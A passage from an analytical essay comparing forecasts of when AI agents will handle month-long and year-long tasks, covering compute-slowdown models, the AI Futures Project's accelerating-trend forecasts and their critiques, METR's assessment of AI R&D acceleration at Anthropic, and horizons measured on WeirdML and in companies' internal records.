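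The estimated slope is about 0.45, so doubling the horizon takes 4.6 times as much effective compute ($A \cdot C$). Whitfill and colleagues don't consider the evidence decisive, since it comes from only two families. It also applies only to the first equation. The forecast also depends on algorithms improving more slowly when researchers have less compute for experiments, which can't be tested by comparing models with the same algorithms.

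### The compute path and the dates

The forecast uses compute figures for OpenAI, the company with the most available data on both compute and horizons. Whitfill and colleagues estimated OpenAI's research spending for 2018 to 2025 from tax filings and Epoch AI's data, leaving out the cost of running models for users. They converted dollars to FLOP with some guesswork about chips, prices and how fully OpenAI used the chips. By these estimates, compute and horizons grew at nearly the same rate, which puts $c$ close to 1.

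The projection uses OpenAI's spending forecasts through 2030, which The Information reported in September 2025, and assumes that chips keep getting cheaper at the 2018–2025 rate. After 2030, it assumes that compute keeps growing at its 2029–2030 rate. The resulting path follows the old trend until about 2028 and then flattens.

| Threshold | Without the slowdown | With the slowdown | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
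| Week, 50% | about 2028 | about 2030 | 2 years |
| Month, 50% | 2029 | 2033 | 4 years |
| Month, 80% | about 2030 | about 2037 | 7 years |
| Year, 50% | about 2031 | about 2039 | about 7.5 years |

The first three delays and the dates without "about" come from Whitfill and colleagues. The other dates and the whole last row are calculated from those delays and a seven-month doubling time.

The delays also imply a severe slowdown. A month is 2.1 doublings beyond a week, and its delay is two years longer, so each doubling takes nearly a year longer than before, or about 19 months in all. This estimate is rough because the published delays are in whole years. With $c$ near 1, compute would be growing about 1.5-fold a year, compared with 3.3-fold on the old trend. The 2033 forecast therefore assumes that OpenAI's spending has almost levelled off.

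In a second version, Whitfill and colleagues let $\gamma$ fall as compute grows, which fits the Llama and Qwen data slightly better. Each doubling of the horizon then takes more compute than the last. The delay for week-long tasks increases from two years to seven, which moves the projected date to about 2035.

### The contestable assumption

Whitfill and colleagues assume that algorithmic progress depends only on experimental compute, which they acknowledge is contestable. This assumption rules out what they call a software-only singularity, in which each generation of AI systems does research that speeds up the development of the next, and progress accelerates without more chips. If AI speeds up its own development enough to offset the slowdown in compute growth, the projected delays shrink or vanish. They say their model holds only until such a process begins.

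The effect of slower compute growth depends heavily on algorithmic progress. The Llama and Qwen slope implies that algorithms improved about 3.5-fold a year, though the 95% interval runs from twofold to 37-fold. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) attributes 46% of horizon growth to algorithms, within a range of 31% to 71%, and the rest to compute. With the 46% estimate, if compute growth halved but algorithms kept improving at their old pace, horizon growth would fall by 27% and the doubling time would rise from seven months to just under ten. If algorithmic progress halved too, the doubling time would rise to 14 months.

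Another version of the projection includes human researchers' contribution to algorithmic progress. Labour has a weight of 0.67 and compute 0.33, and OpenAI's staff keeps growing 1.6-fold a year. Adding human labour makes little difference, since halving compute growth still cuts horizon growth by about 45%, compared with 50% without it.

AI labour could matter much more, because it can grow faster than a human workforce. With the same weights, if compute slowed from quadrupling to doubling each year, research labour would have to grow nearly sevenfold a year to keep horizons on the old trend. A one-off doubling of research speed, like the one METR suspects at Anthropic, would not be enough unless research speed kept rising. AI labour also runs on chips, so a shortage of compute would limit it too.

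### Compute since the forecast

Compute growth had not slowed by late 2026. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), OpenAI's total computing power grew about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025, and the company's president testified that it would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, three times as much as in 2025. In November, Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* put growth in compute spending at threefold a year for OpenAI and fourfold for Anthropic. This is consistent with the scenario, in which the slowdown starts only around 2028.

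OpenAI's spending plans have grown since Whitfill and colleagues used them. In the autumn of 2025, OpenAI expected to spend about $19 billion on training in 2026, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI has reportedly misjudged its cash burn by $80 billion*. A few months later, it expected to spend $32 billion in 2026 and about $65 billion in 2027, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI adds $111 billion to its cash burn forecast*. Its planned spending on all computing has risen too. In September 2025, Reuters' *OpenAI to spend $100 billion over five years on backup servers* (2025) reported $450 billion for server rental through 2030, including the backup servers. An OpenAI presentation from July 2026 listed about $856 billion for compute and infrastructure, according to Stan (2026) in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*, although the two totals may cover different categories.

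Compute growth still slows even with higher spending. The early-2026 plan put training costs at nearly $440 billion through 2030. About $340 billion of that falls in 2028 to 2030, which implies that spending grows about 30% a year after doubling in 2027. If chips also become 30% more cost-effective each year, as Epoch AI estimates they have, compute would grow about 1.7-fold a year, only a little faster than the 1.5-fold implied by the delays in the 2025 scenario.

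Compute growth may also slow for physical reasons. Anthropic's and OpenAI's compute has been growing faster than the world's stock of AI chips because the two companies have been taking a larger share of it. Epoch AI calculates that a combined share of 20% would reach about 80% within five years at recent rates. After that, sustaining fourfold growth would require the industry to more than double its capital spending every year, from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. Larger projects also take longer. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates that each tenfold increase in compute adds about a year between planning and deployment, because companies go from renting chips to building data centres, power plants and eventually chip factories. On that estimate, a trillion-dollar cluster would be delayed from around 2030 to around 2035.

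### Horizons outran compute

The model predicts slower growth in horizons than METR has measured. With $c$ near 1, fourfold annual growth in compute should double horizons every six months. METR's latest doubling time is 3.6 months, or tenfold growth a year, which under the model would require compute to grow tenfold a year as well. Counting only training compute doesn't explain the difference. OpenAI's training budget rose about 3.5-fold from 2025 to 2026. After allowing for better chips, the computing power it bought rose perhaps 4.6-fold, which implies that horizons double every five and a half months.

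The seven-month baseline was wrong, and the ratio of horizon growth to compute growth was apparently not constant either. The version with diminishing returns was the least accurate. It projected week-long tasks around 2035, but GPT-6 Astra reached them in September 2026.

None of this refutes the model's central claim that slower growth in compute would mean proportionally slower growth in horizons, which nobody can test until compute growth slows. But the last two years show that growth in horizons can speed up a lot for reasons other than total compute, and the likely reasons have different implications for a slowdown in compute growth.

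One possible explanation is that companies moved compute from experiments to training. In the model, a fivefold increase in training compute roughly doubles the horizon, ignoring the effect of the lost experiments. But a company can make that shift only once. *METR Time Horizons: Now 10x/Year* proposed another cause, the scaling-up of reinforcement learning from a small base, which would also run out. If either explanation is right, growth will slow even before compute does. If AI is instead speeding up research, the contestable assumption is already failing, and a compute slowdown would reduce growth less than Whitfill and colleagues calculated.

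### The delay from a late-2026 start

Agents are now so far ahead of the old baseline that the delay for month-long tasks largely disappears. The dates below start from 40-hour tasks in November 2026 and apply the scenario's slowdown, in which each doubling takes 2.7 times as long (19 months instead of seven). These dates were calculated for this comparison and are not forecasts by Whitfill and colleagues.

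| Doubling time before the slowdown | Slowdown starts | Working month | Working year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.6 months | Never | July 2027 | July 2028 |
| 3.6 months | January 2028 | July 2027 | July 2029 |
| 3.6 months | November 2026 | July 2028 | June 2031 |
| 7 months | Never | February 2028 | March 2030 |
| 7 months | January 2028 | March 2028 | Late 2033 |

At the recent pace, agents would reach month-long tasks before the slowdown begins, so the four-year delay falls to zero. The delay for year-long tasks would be about one year. The 80% horizon would reach a month between October 2028 and June 2029, a delay of six to 11 months instead of seven years. Even if the slowdown started immediately, agents would reach month-long tasks about five years before the 2033 date.

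A slowdown still matters a great deal only in the last row. If the recent speed-up was temporary and growth in compute also slows in 2028, agents reach month-long tasks just after the slowdown starts. The 3.6 doublings in task length from a month to a year then take more than five and a half years.

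## The AI Futures Project and year-long tasks on an accelerating trend

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, expects each doubling of the task horizon to take less time than the one before, whereas Whitfill and colleagues expect doublings to take longer once growth in compute slows. On such a superexponential trend as the AI Futures Project expects, agents could go from month-long to year-long tasks in well under a year. The group published its first dates in April 2025, moved them later over the rest of that year, and then moved them earlier in 2026.

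### How much acceleration changes the date

If the first doubling takes $D$ months and each later one takes a fraction $r$ of the time of the one before, the waits are $D$, $Dr$, $Dr^2$ and so on. Together, $n$ doublings take

$$D + Dr + \dots + Dr^{n-1} = \frac{D(1 - r^n)}{1 - r}$$

Going from a working week (40 hours) to a working year (2,000 hours) takes 5.6 doublings. METR's latest figure for the doubling time, $D$, is 3.6 months. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, $r$ is 0.9, $r^n$ is about 0.55, and the wait is 16 months. If the doubling time stays constant, the wait is 20 months.

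The table applies the formula at four rates, starting from 40 hours in November 2026. None of these dates is the group's own forecast.

| Each doubling compared with the last | Working month | Working year | Infinite horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% longer | July 2027 | January 2029 | Never |
| Same length | July 2027 | July 2028 | Never |
| 10% shorter | June 2027 | March 2028 | November 2029 |
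| 20% shorter | June 2027 | December 2027 | May 2028 |

The projected dates for month-long tasks all fall within about five weeks of each other, so forecasters will learn almost nothing about whether the trend is accelerating from when agents reach a month-long horizon. The projected dates for year-long tasks are up to 13 months apart.

The last column follows from the same formula. When $r$ is below 1, $r^n$ shrinks towards zero, so even infinitely many doublings take only $D/(1-r)$ months. On the accelerating trend, the horizon therefore becomes infinite on a particular date, and much of the debate over the group's forecasts is about whether that makes sense.

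### Why the group expects doublings to get faster

Lifland and Jurkovic (2025), in *Timelines Forecast*, a supplement to *AI 2027*, gave two main reasons for expecting the trend to accelerate. The first was the faster growth that METR had found in 2024–2025. The second was that, for people, the step from one-month to two-month tasks seems smaller than the step from one-day to two-day tasks, since someone who can plan a month of work already has most of the skills needed to plan two. They admitted that this might not apply to AI, which had so far relied more on knowledge than on general reasoning.

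They modeled this by making each doubling take 10% less time than the last. In the model, going from one working month to two takes 63% as long as going from one working day to two.

Lifland gave acceleration a 45% chance and Jurkovic 40%. Both gave a 10% chance to a slowing trend, in which each doubling takes longer than the last, and the rest to a constant trend. These odds exclude the speedup from AI accelerating AI research, which the model applied to every curve, so even its "exponential" runs accelerated.

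The group has also repeated the argument Kokotajlo put to METR, that the trend "must shoot to infinity in finite time" if AI will eventually outperform people at tasks of every length. A physicist commenting on the AI Futures Project's blog objected that a superhuman AI needs only a horizon longer than anything one person could achieve in a lifetime. The objection seems right. Forty working years is 80,000 hours, or 5.3 doublings beyond a single year, and agents would reach that finite horizon in early 2030 at a constant 3.6 months per doubling.

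### The horizon path behind *AI 2027*

In the scenario, a superhuman coder arrives in March 2027. This is an AI that can do any coding task the best engineer at a leading AI company can do, but much faster and more cheaply. Lifland's median estimate of the 80% horizon it would need was ten working years, with an 80% interval from one month to 1,200 years, while Jurkovic's median was a month and a half.

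The AI Futures Project's model started from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 80% horizon of 15 minutes and assumed the first doubling would take 4.5 months. The table shows the resulting projections, without any speed-up from AI doing research.

| Date | 80% horizon, each doubling 10% shorter | 80% horizon, constant doublings | METR's measurements |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2025 | 1 h 20 min | 1 h 10 min | – |
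| April 2026 | 2.6 h | 2.0 h | 3.1 h (Claude Mythos Preview) |
| September 2026 | 7.8 h | 4.2 h | 3.5 to 7 h (inferred for GPT-6 Astra) |

On the accelerating path, AI agents can complete tasks of a working month by July 2027 and tasks of a working year by December 2027. On the constant path, they reach these lengths in August 2028 and January 2030. The scenario's superhuman coder arrives nine months before the accelerating path reaches year-long tasks, partly because AI speeds up research in the scenario.

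The measurements so far fit both paths. Mythos Preview was slightly above the accelerating path. The inferred range for Astra runs from just below the constant path to just below the accelerating one. By the summer of 2027, the accelerating path will be about ten times higher than the constant one, a large enough gap to tell them apart despite measurement error.

In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, estimated that overall progress on quantitative measures was at about 65% of the pace predicted in the group's scenario. METR's 80% horizon had advanced at 1.04 times the pace of a central run of the April 2025 model that matched the scenario's speed, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the curve on an erroneous graph that the group had shared with readers.

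The lower grade is a fairer assessment of what the public saw. Lifland plotted real runs of the model against the graph only after a critic questioned it, so readers in April 2025 could not have compared METR's results with the trajectory that later scored 1.04.

By July 2026 the overall estimate had risen to 75%, and in August the AI Futures Project gave a range of 70–90%. Some of the increase probably comes from a change in method, because the August grading dropped older predictions, including benchmark scores for mid-2025. The scenario had predicted that SWE-bench Verified scores would rise from 72% to 85% by then, but the best actual score was 74.5%, a gain of about a fifth of the predicted rise.

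### titotal's critique

The fullest attack on the model came in June 2025 from titotal (2025), in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*. titotal, a computational physicist who writes under a pseudonym, worked through the code and rewrote the group's verbal rule as an equation. In the notation used above, the horizon after $t$ months is

$$H(t) = H_0 \cdot 2^{\,\ln\left(1 - (1-r)t/D\right)/\ln r}$$

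where $H_0$ is the starting horizon. The logarithm's argument hits zero at $t = D/(1-r)$, and there the horizon becomes infinite. With the group's numbers this happens after 45 months, in late 2028. When titotal asked the equation for the horizon in 2030, it returned a complex number.

The date when the horizon becomes infinite depends only on $D$ and $r$, not on the starting horizon or the horizon required for a superhuman coder. An AI that began with a horizon of one nanosecond would still pass a threshold of a trillion years before that date. A Reddit user lowered the starting horizon in the full simulation from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, a cut of 36 doublings. The most likely date for a superhuman coder stayed in 2026, and the median moved only to 2035.

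This is a serious problem for a forecast meant to extrapolate from measured abilities, because on this curve the measurements hardly affect the result. The most important parameter is $r$, which was fixed at 0.9 in the original model with no explanation or allowance for uncertainty.

titotal also found the arguments for acceleration too weak to support any particular curve. The faster growth of 2024–2025 could be a move to a quicker exponential, or a temporary boost. As for skills, an amateur following tutorials can do many week-long coding jobs, whereas a year-long job needs someone with years of experience. Language models learn from examples, and there are far more examples of short tasks than of long ones, so longer tasks might get harder for them instead of easier.

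Two accelerating curves, each with three free parameters, fit METR's original data about equally well. One was the type the AI Futures Project uses, in which each doubling takes 8.4% less time than the last, and it gave an infinite horizon before 2030. The other gave a horizon of a few months in 2030. Forecasts that assume superexponential growth therefore still depend on which curve is chosen.

titotal had two further complaints about the modelling:

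- Speed-up from AI research: run backwards, the model implied that AI progress in early 2025 was about 66% faster than in 2022. Jurkovic himself thought that AI tools had added only 3–30% to algorithmic progress.
- The shared graph: the curve did not come from the model at all. The original version also left out METR's two oldest models and showed Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 80% horizon as 30 minutes instead of 15.

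A bug probably explains the first complaint. The code was meant to grow only the part of the research multiplier above 1, but it grew the whole multiplier. The intended formula can't fall below 1 when run backwards, so it would not have produced the implausible figure for 2022. In Lifland and Jurkovic's example, the bug gave a speed-up of 3.06 halfway to a superhuman coder, instead of the intended 1.87. They later estimated that the bug had shifted the model's median by about nine months.

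Lifland replied for himself and Kokotajlo. They conceded several mistakes, including the graph, and paid titotal a $500 bounty, but they did not concede the main point. They argued that nobody has data on month-long or year-long horizons, so a forecaster can either use judgment or leave out very important factors. They considered their model the least bad one.

They also replied to the nanosecond example, arguing that the case for acceleration gets stronger as tasks get longer, since going from 100 years to 1,000 looks much easier than going from one day to ten. A forecaster starting from nanoseconds should therefore not assume acceleration from the outset. This is a reasonable defence of the idea, but the original code didn't work that way. Lifland had changed it in May 2025, making acceleration more likely to begin at longer horizons and adding uncertainty about its rate.

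The May update also allowed for diminishing returns in research, which alone delayed the median by 13 months. In total, the median for a superhuman coder moved 18 months, from August 2027 to February 2029. Such a large shift within five weeks of publication supports titotal's view that the original dates were fragile, although Lifland made these changes in response to another critic, before titotal's post appeared.

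### The AI Futures Model and its dates in 2026

In December 2025, the group replaced that year's earlier model with the AI Futures Model. The new model's time horizons depend on effective compute (training compute adjusted for better algorithms) instead of directly on time. The model's main milestone is the Automated Coder, the point at which a leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

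The forecast was still sensitive to acceleration. One parameter controls how much easier each doubling gets. A forum commenter set it to 1, which makes horizons grow exponentially with effective compute, and the model then projected that the Automated Coder would arrive in 2042. At the time, Kokotajlo's median was late 2029 and Lifland's was early 2032.

Removing the acceleration alone would not cause a delay that long. Kokotajlo then thought an Automated Coder would need an 80% horizon of three years. At 5.5 months per doubling, his estimate in December, a constant trend from GPT-5's 25 minutes would reach three years at the end of 2031. The other ten years presumably come from slower growth in compute and research staff, both of which the group expects. Acceleration in the horizon trend was offsetting that slowdown. If the trend does not accelerate but the rest of the model is right, year-long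 tasks should arrive much later than the group expects.

titotal told the commenter that METR's exponential had held up for nearly a year while the superexponential forecast had not. That was too generous to METR's long-term line, but the faster line did hold up, and it was an exponential too.

The group revised its dates in April 2026, after the release of Claude Opus 4.6. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) cut the estimated current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 (Kokotajlo) and 4.5 (Lifland), mainly because TH1.1 showed a faster trend and new models stayed on it. Kokotajlo also lowered his estimate of the 80% horizon required for an Automated Coder from three years to one, because Opus 4.6 had impressed him. His median date moved to mid-2028 and Lifland's to mid-2030.

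A rough calculation shows which of Kokotajlo's changes mattered. It starts from Opus 4.6's 80% horizon of just over an hour in February 2026, uses the 10% rule from the 2025 model, and ignores compute and research speed-ups.

| Doubling time | Required 80% horizon | Date if each doubling is 10% shorter | Date if doublings stay constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.5 months | 3 years | June 2029 | October 2031 |
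| 5.5 months | 1 year | March 2029 | January 2031 |
| 4 months | 3 years | July 2028 | March 2030 |
| 4 months | 1 year | May 2028 | September 2029 |

The accelerating dates come close to Kokotajlo's published medians, late 2029 before the update and mid-2028 after it. Nearly all of the shift comes from the change in doubling time. Cutting the requirement from three years to one brings the date forward by only two or three months, because the last doublings are short. On a constant trend, the same cut would bring it forward by six to nine months. This is a milder version of the insensitivity that titotal complained about. It is also useful, because nobody knows what horizon an Automated Coder needs, and on an accelerating trend the date depends little on it.

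In its August 2026 update, the AI Futures Project stopped relying on horizons alone and added two other methods, based on company revenue and on coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies. It called the weaknesses of the horizon method "huge". No one could say what horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite horizon does, and forecasters who disagreed about acceleration got vastly different dates.

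The group gave coding uplift the most weight. In its simplest form, the method assumes that uplift minus 1 grows exponentially. Kokotajlo estimated a current uplift of 2, a doubling time of 5 months and an uplift of 20 for an Automated Coder. Uplift minus 1 therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. That puts the Automated Coder in May 2028, the same month as the rough horizon calculation.

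Kokotajlo was struck that all three methods gave similar dates, which made him slightly more confident. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because the same people chose the parameters for every method, though they say they tried not to look at the results first, and all three methods use the model's projection of effective compute. Coding uplift is also hard to measure. Kokotajlo's figure of 2 lies between a METR study's estimate of 1.04 to 1.2, which METR thought was biased downward, and the figure of 4 from a survey of Anthropic staff. Starting from 1.04, which he treats as roughly a lower bound, the same calculation gives spring 2030.

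### METR's report on Anthropic

On 5 November 2026 METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which gave outsiders a kind of evidence they had not had before. A small team spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staffing and AI use, and interviewed about 15 employees. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR took no payment, although Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

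METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised if the true multiple were near 1.3 or 3. On the main measure, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9.

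When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports that METR saw two possible reasons for the difference. The index may have underrated Anthropic's earlier models, which would exaggerate the acceleration, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do.

METR guessed that AI's help with research accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration, though other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year.

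Outsiders can't check most of this because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help competitors. METR was allowed to disclose that there were redactions, and it says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

The published graph can also be read in more than one way. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew it with different trend lines and found that a one-time jump with Anthropic's Mythos models, followed by growth at 1.63 times the earlier rate, also fit the data well. A jump would be less alarming than a lasting doubling of the pace, though growth would still be considerably faster than before.

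METR's horizon measurements provide a rough check. From Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Opus 4.5, Anthropic's 50% horizon doubled about every 3.7 months. From Opus 4.5 to Mythos Preview, which probably had a horizon of 17.4 hours, it doubled in 2.6 months. That is about 1.4 times as fast, but the estimate depends on one model whose horizon was above the range METR considers reliable. From Mythos Preview to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, the record went back to doubling about every four months. The horizons fit dprkay's jump at least as well as a steady doubling of the pace, although the last comparison is between models from different companies, measured on different task sets.

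Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, compared the findings with Anthropic's policy. The policy defines dramatic acceleration as progress that is twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and that AI plausibly caused. She judged that Anthropic had already crossed this threshold, while the company had told prospective investors that it "may imminently" do so.

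### A forecast without horizons

In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, published five days after METR's report, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) moved the group's dates for a superhuman AI researcher much earlier. This milestone is roughly the point at which a company would prefer AI alone to a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. In August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. Now all of them expected it in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown.

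They named METR's report as the biggest reason. They estimated that it implied AI was speeding up progress to 1.7 times its rate without AI's help, five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. In August, they had found less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November, even in their most aggressive model runs.

| Method | Date for a superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extending recent gains in research taste (judgment about which experiments to run) | July or September 2027 |
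| Extending staff estimates of AI's effect on their productivity | Mid-2028 |
| Extending the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI has automated | Late 2027 |
| Extending the research speed-up gained per point on the Epoch Capabilities Index | July or December 2027 |
| AI Futures Model, keeping only runs with a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |

None of these methods extrapolates METR's task horizons, so the new forecast isn't another projection of the horizon trend. METR's update ten days later, with its week-long horizons, doesn't directly support or undermine the forecast.

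The February 2027 date deserves the least trust. It comes from runs that were very unlikely under the model, which may mean that the model is wrong. Lifland and colleagues acknowledge this and looked for the fault, but reached no strong conclusions. When they also required the runs to have a speed-up of only 1.2 in May 2026, the predicted date moved later.

The AI Futures Project's other dates depend less on the model but still assume that the recent pace is real and will last. If the true acceleration at Anthropic is 1.3, the bottom of METR's range, AI's share of it is about 1.2. The group assumed that same figure for May, so most of the surprise that prompted the revision would disappear.

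The group gave no new date for year-long tasks. If a superhuman AI researcher needs at least a one-year horizon at a 50% success rate and arrives by the end of 2027, horizons have to grow fiftyfold in about 13 months. Starting from METR's doubling time of 3.6 months, each doubling would have to take about 20% less time than the last, twice the reduction the group assumed in April 2025.

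## Projections checked against other kinds of work

Nearly every projected date so far is based on METR's tasks. METR's 2025 tests did not settle whether horizons on other kinds of work are just shorter or also grow more slowly. Some further evidence comes from WeirdML, a separate benchmark, and from AI companies' records of the work their staff give to agents.

### WeirdML

WeirdML consists of 17 unusual machine-learning problems. In one, the model gets sets of 512 points, some tracing a shape and the rest noise, and must train a classifier to name the shape. It submits a single script, which must finish within two minutes on one graphics card. *WeirdML Time Horizons*, by the benchmark's creator, gives 50% time horizons for ten models, each the best on WeirdML when it came out. The horizons rise from 24 minutes for GPT-4 in June 2023 to 37.7 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, doubling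 every 4.8 months (interval 3.8 to 5.8).

This is close to METR's 4.3 months for models since 2023, but the horizons themselves are much longer than METR's:

| Model | WeirdML horizon | METR horizon | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 1.1 h | 6.4 min (TH1) | 10 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) | 1.9 h | 18.2 min (TH1) | 6 |
| GPT-5 | 14.5 h | 3.6 h (TH1.1) | 4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 37.7 h | 12 h (TH1.1) | 3 |

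The most likely reason is that nobody timed people working on WeirdML's problems. The author asked four language models (GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 and Grok 4) to predict how long a median AI researcher would take to reach scores of 25%, 50%, 70%, 90% and 95% on each problem. The prompts described the problem and the researcher's working conditions, and included earlier AI-written scripts with their scores. The author then counted each attempt by a tested model as a pass or a fail at each of the five scores and fitted a logistic curve much as METR does.

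The times predicted by the four models sometimes differed by more than a factor of ten. The author had predicted times for three of the problems before seeing the models' predictions, and the author's times were three times lower at the 25% score and eight times lower at 95%. Scaling all the times to match the author's lowers the horizons by a factor of three to eight. This brings them close to METR's, although the author thinks the agreement is probably a coincidence.

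WeirdML's baseline also differs from METR's in that its imaginary researcher works without AI, while METR let people use language models on the RE-Bench problems. Help from AI shortens the human completion times, which in turn shortens METR's horizons.

Growth is also slower with the corrected times, with a doubling time of 5.7 months instead of 4.8. This is because the author's corrections are largest at the highest scores, which matter most for the newest models.

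A deeper problem is that GPT-5's horizon was shorter at high scores than at low ones when the author fitted the two separately, and the corrected times made this mismatch worse. Some problems need a lot of routine code, while others need one good idea and a little code. Both kinds could take a person equally long, but AI presumably has a much bigger advantage on the first.

If the time horizon starts at Opus 4.6's 37.7 hours and doubles every 4.8 months, agents reach month-long WeirdML tasks in December 2026 and year-long ones in May 2028. With the author's corrections, they reach month-long tasks between November 2027 and July 2028, and year-long ones between July 2029 and March 2030. Both calculations use the same passes and fails and differ only in a guess about human speed, which delays the month-long date by 11 to 19 months. Dates based on METR's TH2 have a similar weakness, since most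 of its human times are estimates too.

### Work that OpenAI and Google give to agents

WeirdML is still a set of short scripts that a program scores. Companies' internal records reflect ordinary work more closely, because researchers choose the tasks for their own purposes rather than for ease of grading.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 18 November, examines how coding agents are changing the company's research. It groups the tasks that researchers assigned by the time a person would need, and estimates how often agents finished them without human help. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the rates for two groups:

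| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

A month after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, agents were still failing more than half of the two-to-four-hour tasks. METR puts the model's 50% horizon at about 40 hours.

The table below gives rough estimates of the horizons, calculated from the four percentages. The calculation assumes that all tasks in a group have the same length (2.8 or 5.7 hours, the groups' geometric midpoints) and draws METR's logistic curve through the two points for each month. These estimates are not OpenAI's own figures.

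| | March 2026 | October 2026 | Implied doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon | 51 min | 2 h 13 min | 5 months |
| 80% horizon | 13 min | 16 min | 19 months |

At a 50% success rate, the time horizon on OpenAI's own work is about one-eighteenth of METR's figure for Astra, but it doubles about as fast as the horizon on WeirdML. At an 80% success rate, the horizon on OpenAI's work has barely changed.

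The second row is much less reliable than the first. A two-parameter curve always fits two points exactly, so these data can't test the fit, and the 80% horizons are far shorter than the shortest task in either group. If agents had completed 48% of the two-to-four-hour tasks in October instead of 46%, the 80% horizon would be 26 minutes and its doubling time just under seven months.

OpenAI also warned that the rates do not isolate changes in the agents' ability, because it had updated its method for the comparison and researchers may have changed what they assigned. A change in assignments seems likely given the growth in usage. The median researcher's daily agent use, valued at list prices, rose 62% between September and October, though part of that may reflect more expensive models. Success rates understate the agents' improvement if researchers hand over harder jobs as agents improve,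 and overstate it if researchers learn which jobs agents are good at.

A single horizon also hides big differences between kinds of work. From 1 August to 18 October, agents succeeded without help 79% of the time when monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25% of the time when writing code for running and serving models. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) quotes OpenAI's view that "humans are still central to AI development".

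In October, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), the safety report for one of its leading models, similarly found no significant acceleration of AI research from end to end. AI was automating some parts of the work, but people remained involved.

### Naam's critique

Ramez Naam, a futurist and science fiction writer, thinks these records show that the forecasts are badly wrong. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, November 2026) compares OpenAI's and Google's internal 80% horizons with the horizons that benchmarks imply. Naam argues that benchmarks miss the messiness of real work because they favour clear-cut tasks, whose success a program can judge. His earlier essay, *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (Naam, September 2026), gave a sceptic's view of self-improving AI.

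METR has not measured every model in his comparison, so he uses horizons converted from scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). A conversion of this kind starts with models that have both an ECI score and a METR horizon $h$, and fits a straight line to the logarithm of the horizon:

$$\ln h = a + b \cdot \text{ECI}$$

The line then gives an estimated horizon for any other model from its ECI score. Extrapolating the index gives estimates of future horizons too, and Naam cites an extrapolation by the writer Benjamin Todd as an example.

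The conversion from ECI to time horizon is weak for the best models because each extra ECI point multiplies the horizon by the same factor. A modest error in the score or the slope therefore becomes a large error in hours, especially above the range METR has measured. ECI also does not measure task length, as Malo and colleagues noted. WeirdML is one of ECI's components, so WeirdML and ECI are not independent checks on METR.

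Naam gives several ratios, which look inconsistent until one works out what each compares. His estimate for the best model on 1 September is an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours, which he puts at 133 times OpenAI's internal figure and 177 times Google's. The internal horizons are therefore about 12 minutes and 9 minutes. Multiplying those by his other ratios recovers the remaining benchmark horizons:

| Naam's comparison | Ratio for OpenAI | Ratio for Google | Implied 80% horizon on the benchmark side |
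|---|---|---|---|
| ECI estimate for the same model | 33 | 41 | 6.6 h and 6.2 h |
| ECI estimate for the best model on 1 September | 133 | 177 | 26.7 h |
| *AI 2027* scenario | 111 | 114 | 22 h and 17 h |

The ratios of 33 and 41 are the useful ones because they compare a model's benchmark performance with the same model's record at work. The ratios of 133 and 177 also include the difference between that model and the best one available, a factor of about four.

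The 26.7-hour estimate is also hard to believe. Claude Mythos Preview had an 80% horizon of 3.1 hours in April, so the record would have had to double about every seven weeks over the summer to reach 26.7 hours. METR's November figure for GPT-6 Astra, about 40 hours at 50%, suggests an 80% horizon of 3.5 to 7 hours. A model with a similar 50% horizon would need a far steeper success curve than METR found for GPT-5 or Opus 4.6 to reach 26.7 hours at 80%.

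The *AI 2027* ratios test the scenario as published. The group's April 2025 model gives a task length of about 11 hours for mid-October 2026 on its accelerating path, before any speed-up from AI research. Using that figure would halve the ratio for OpenAI.

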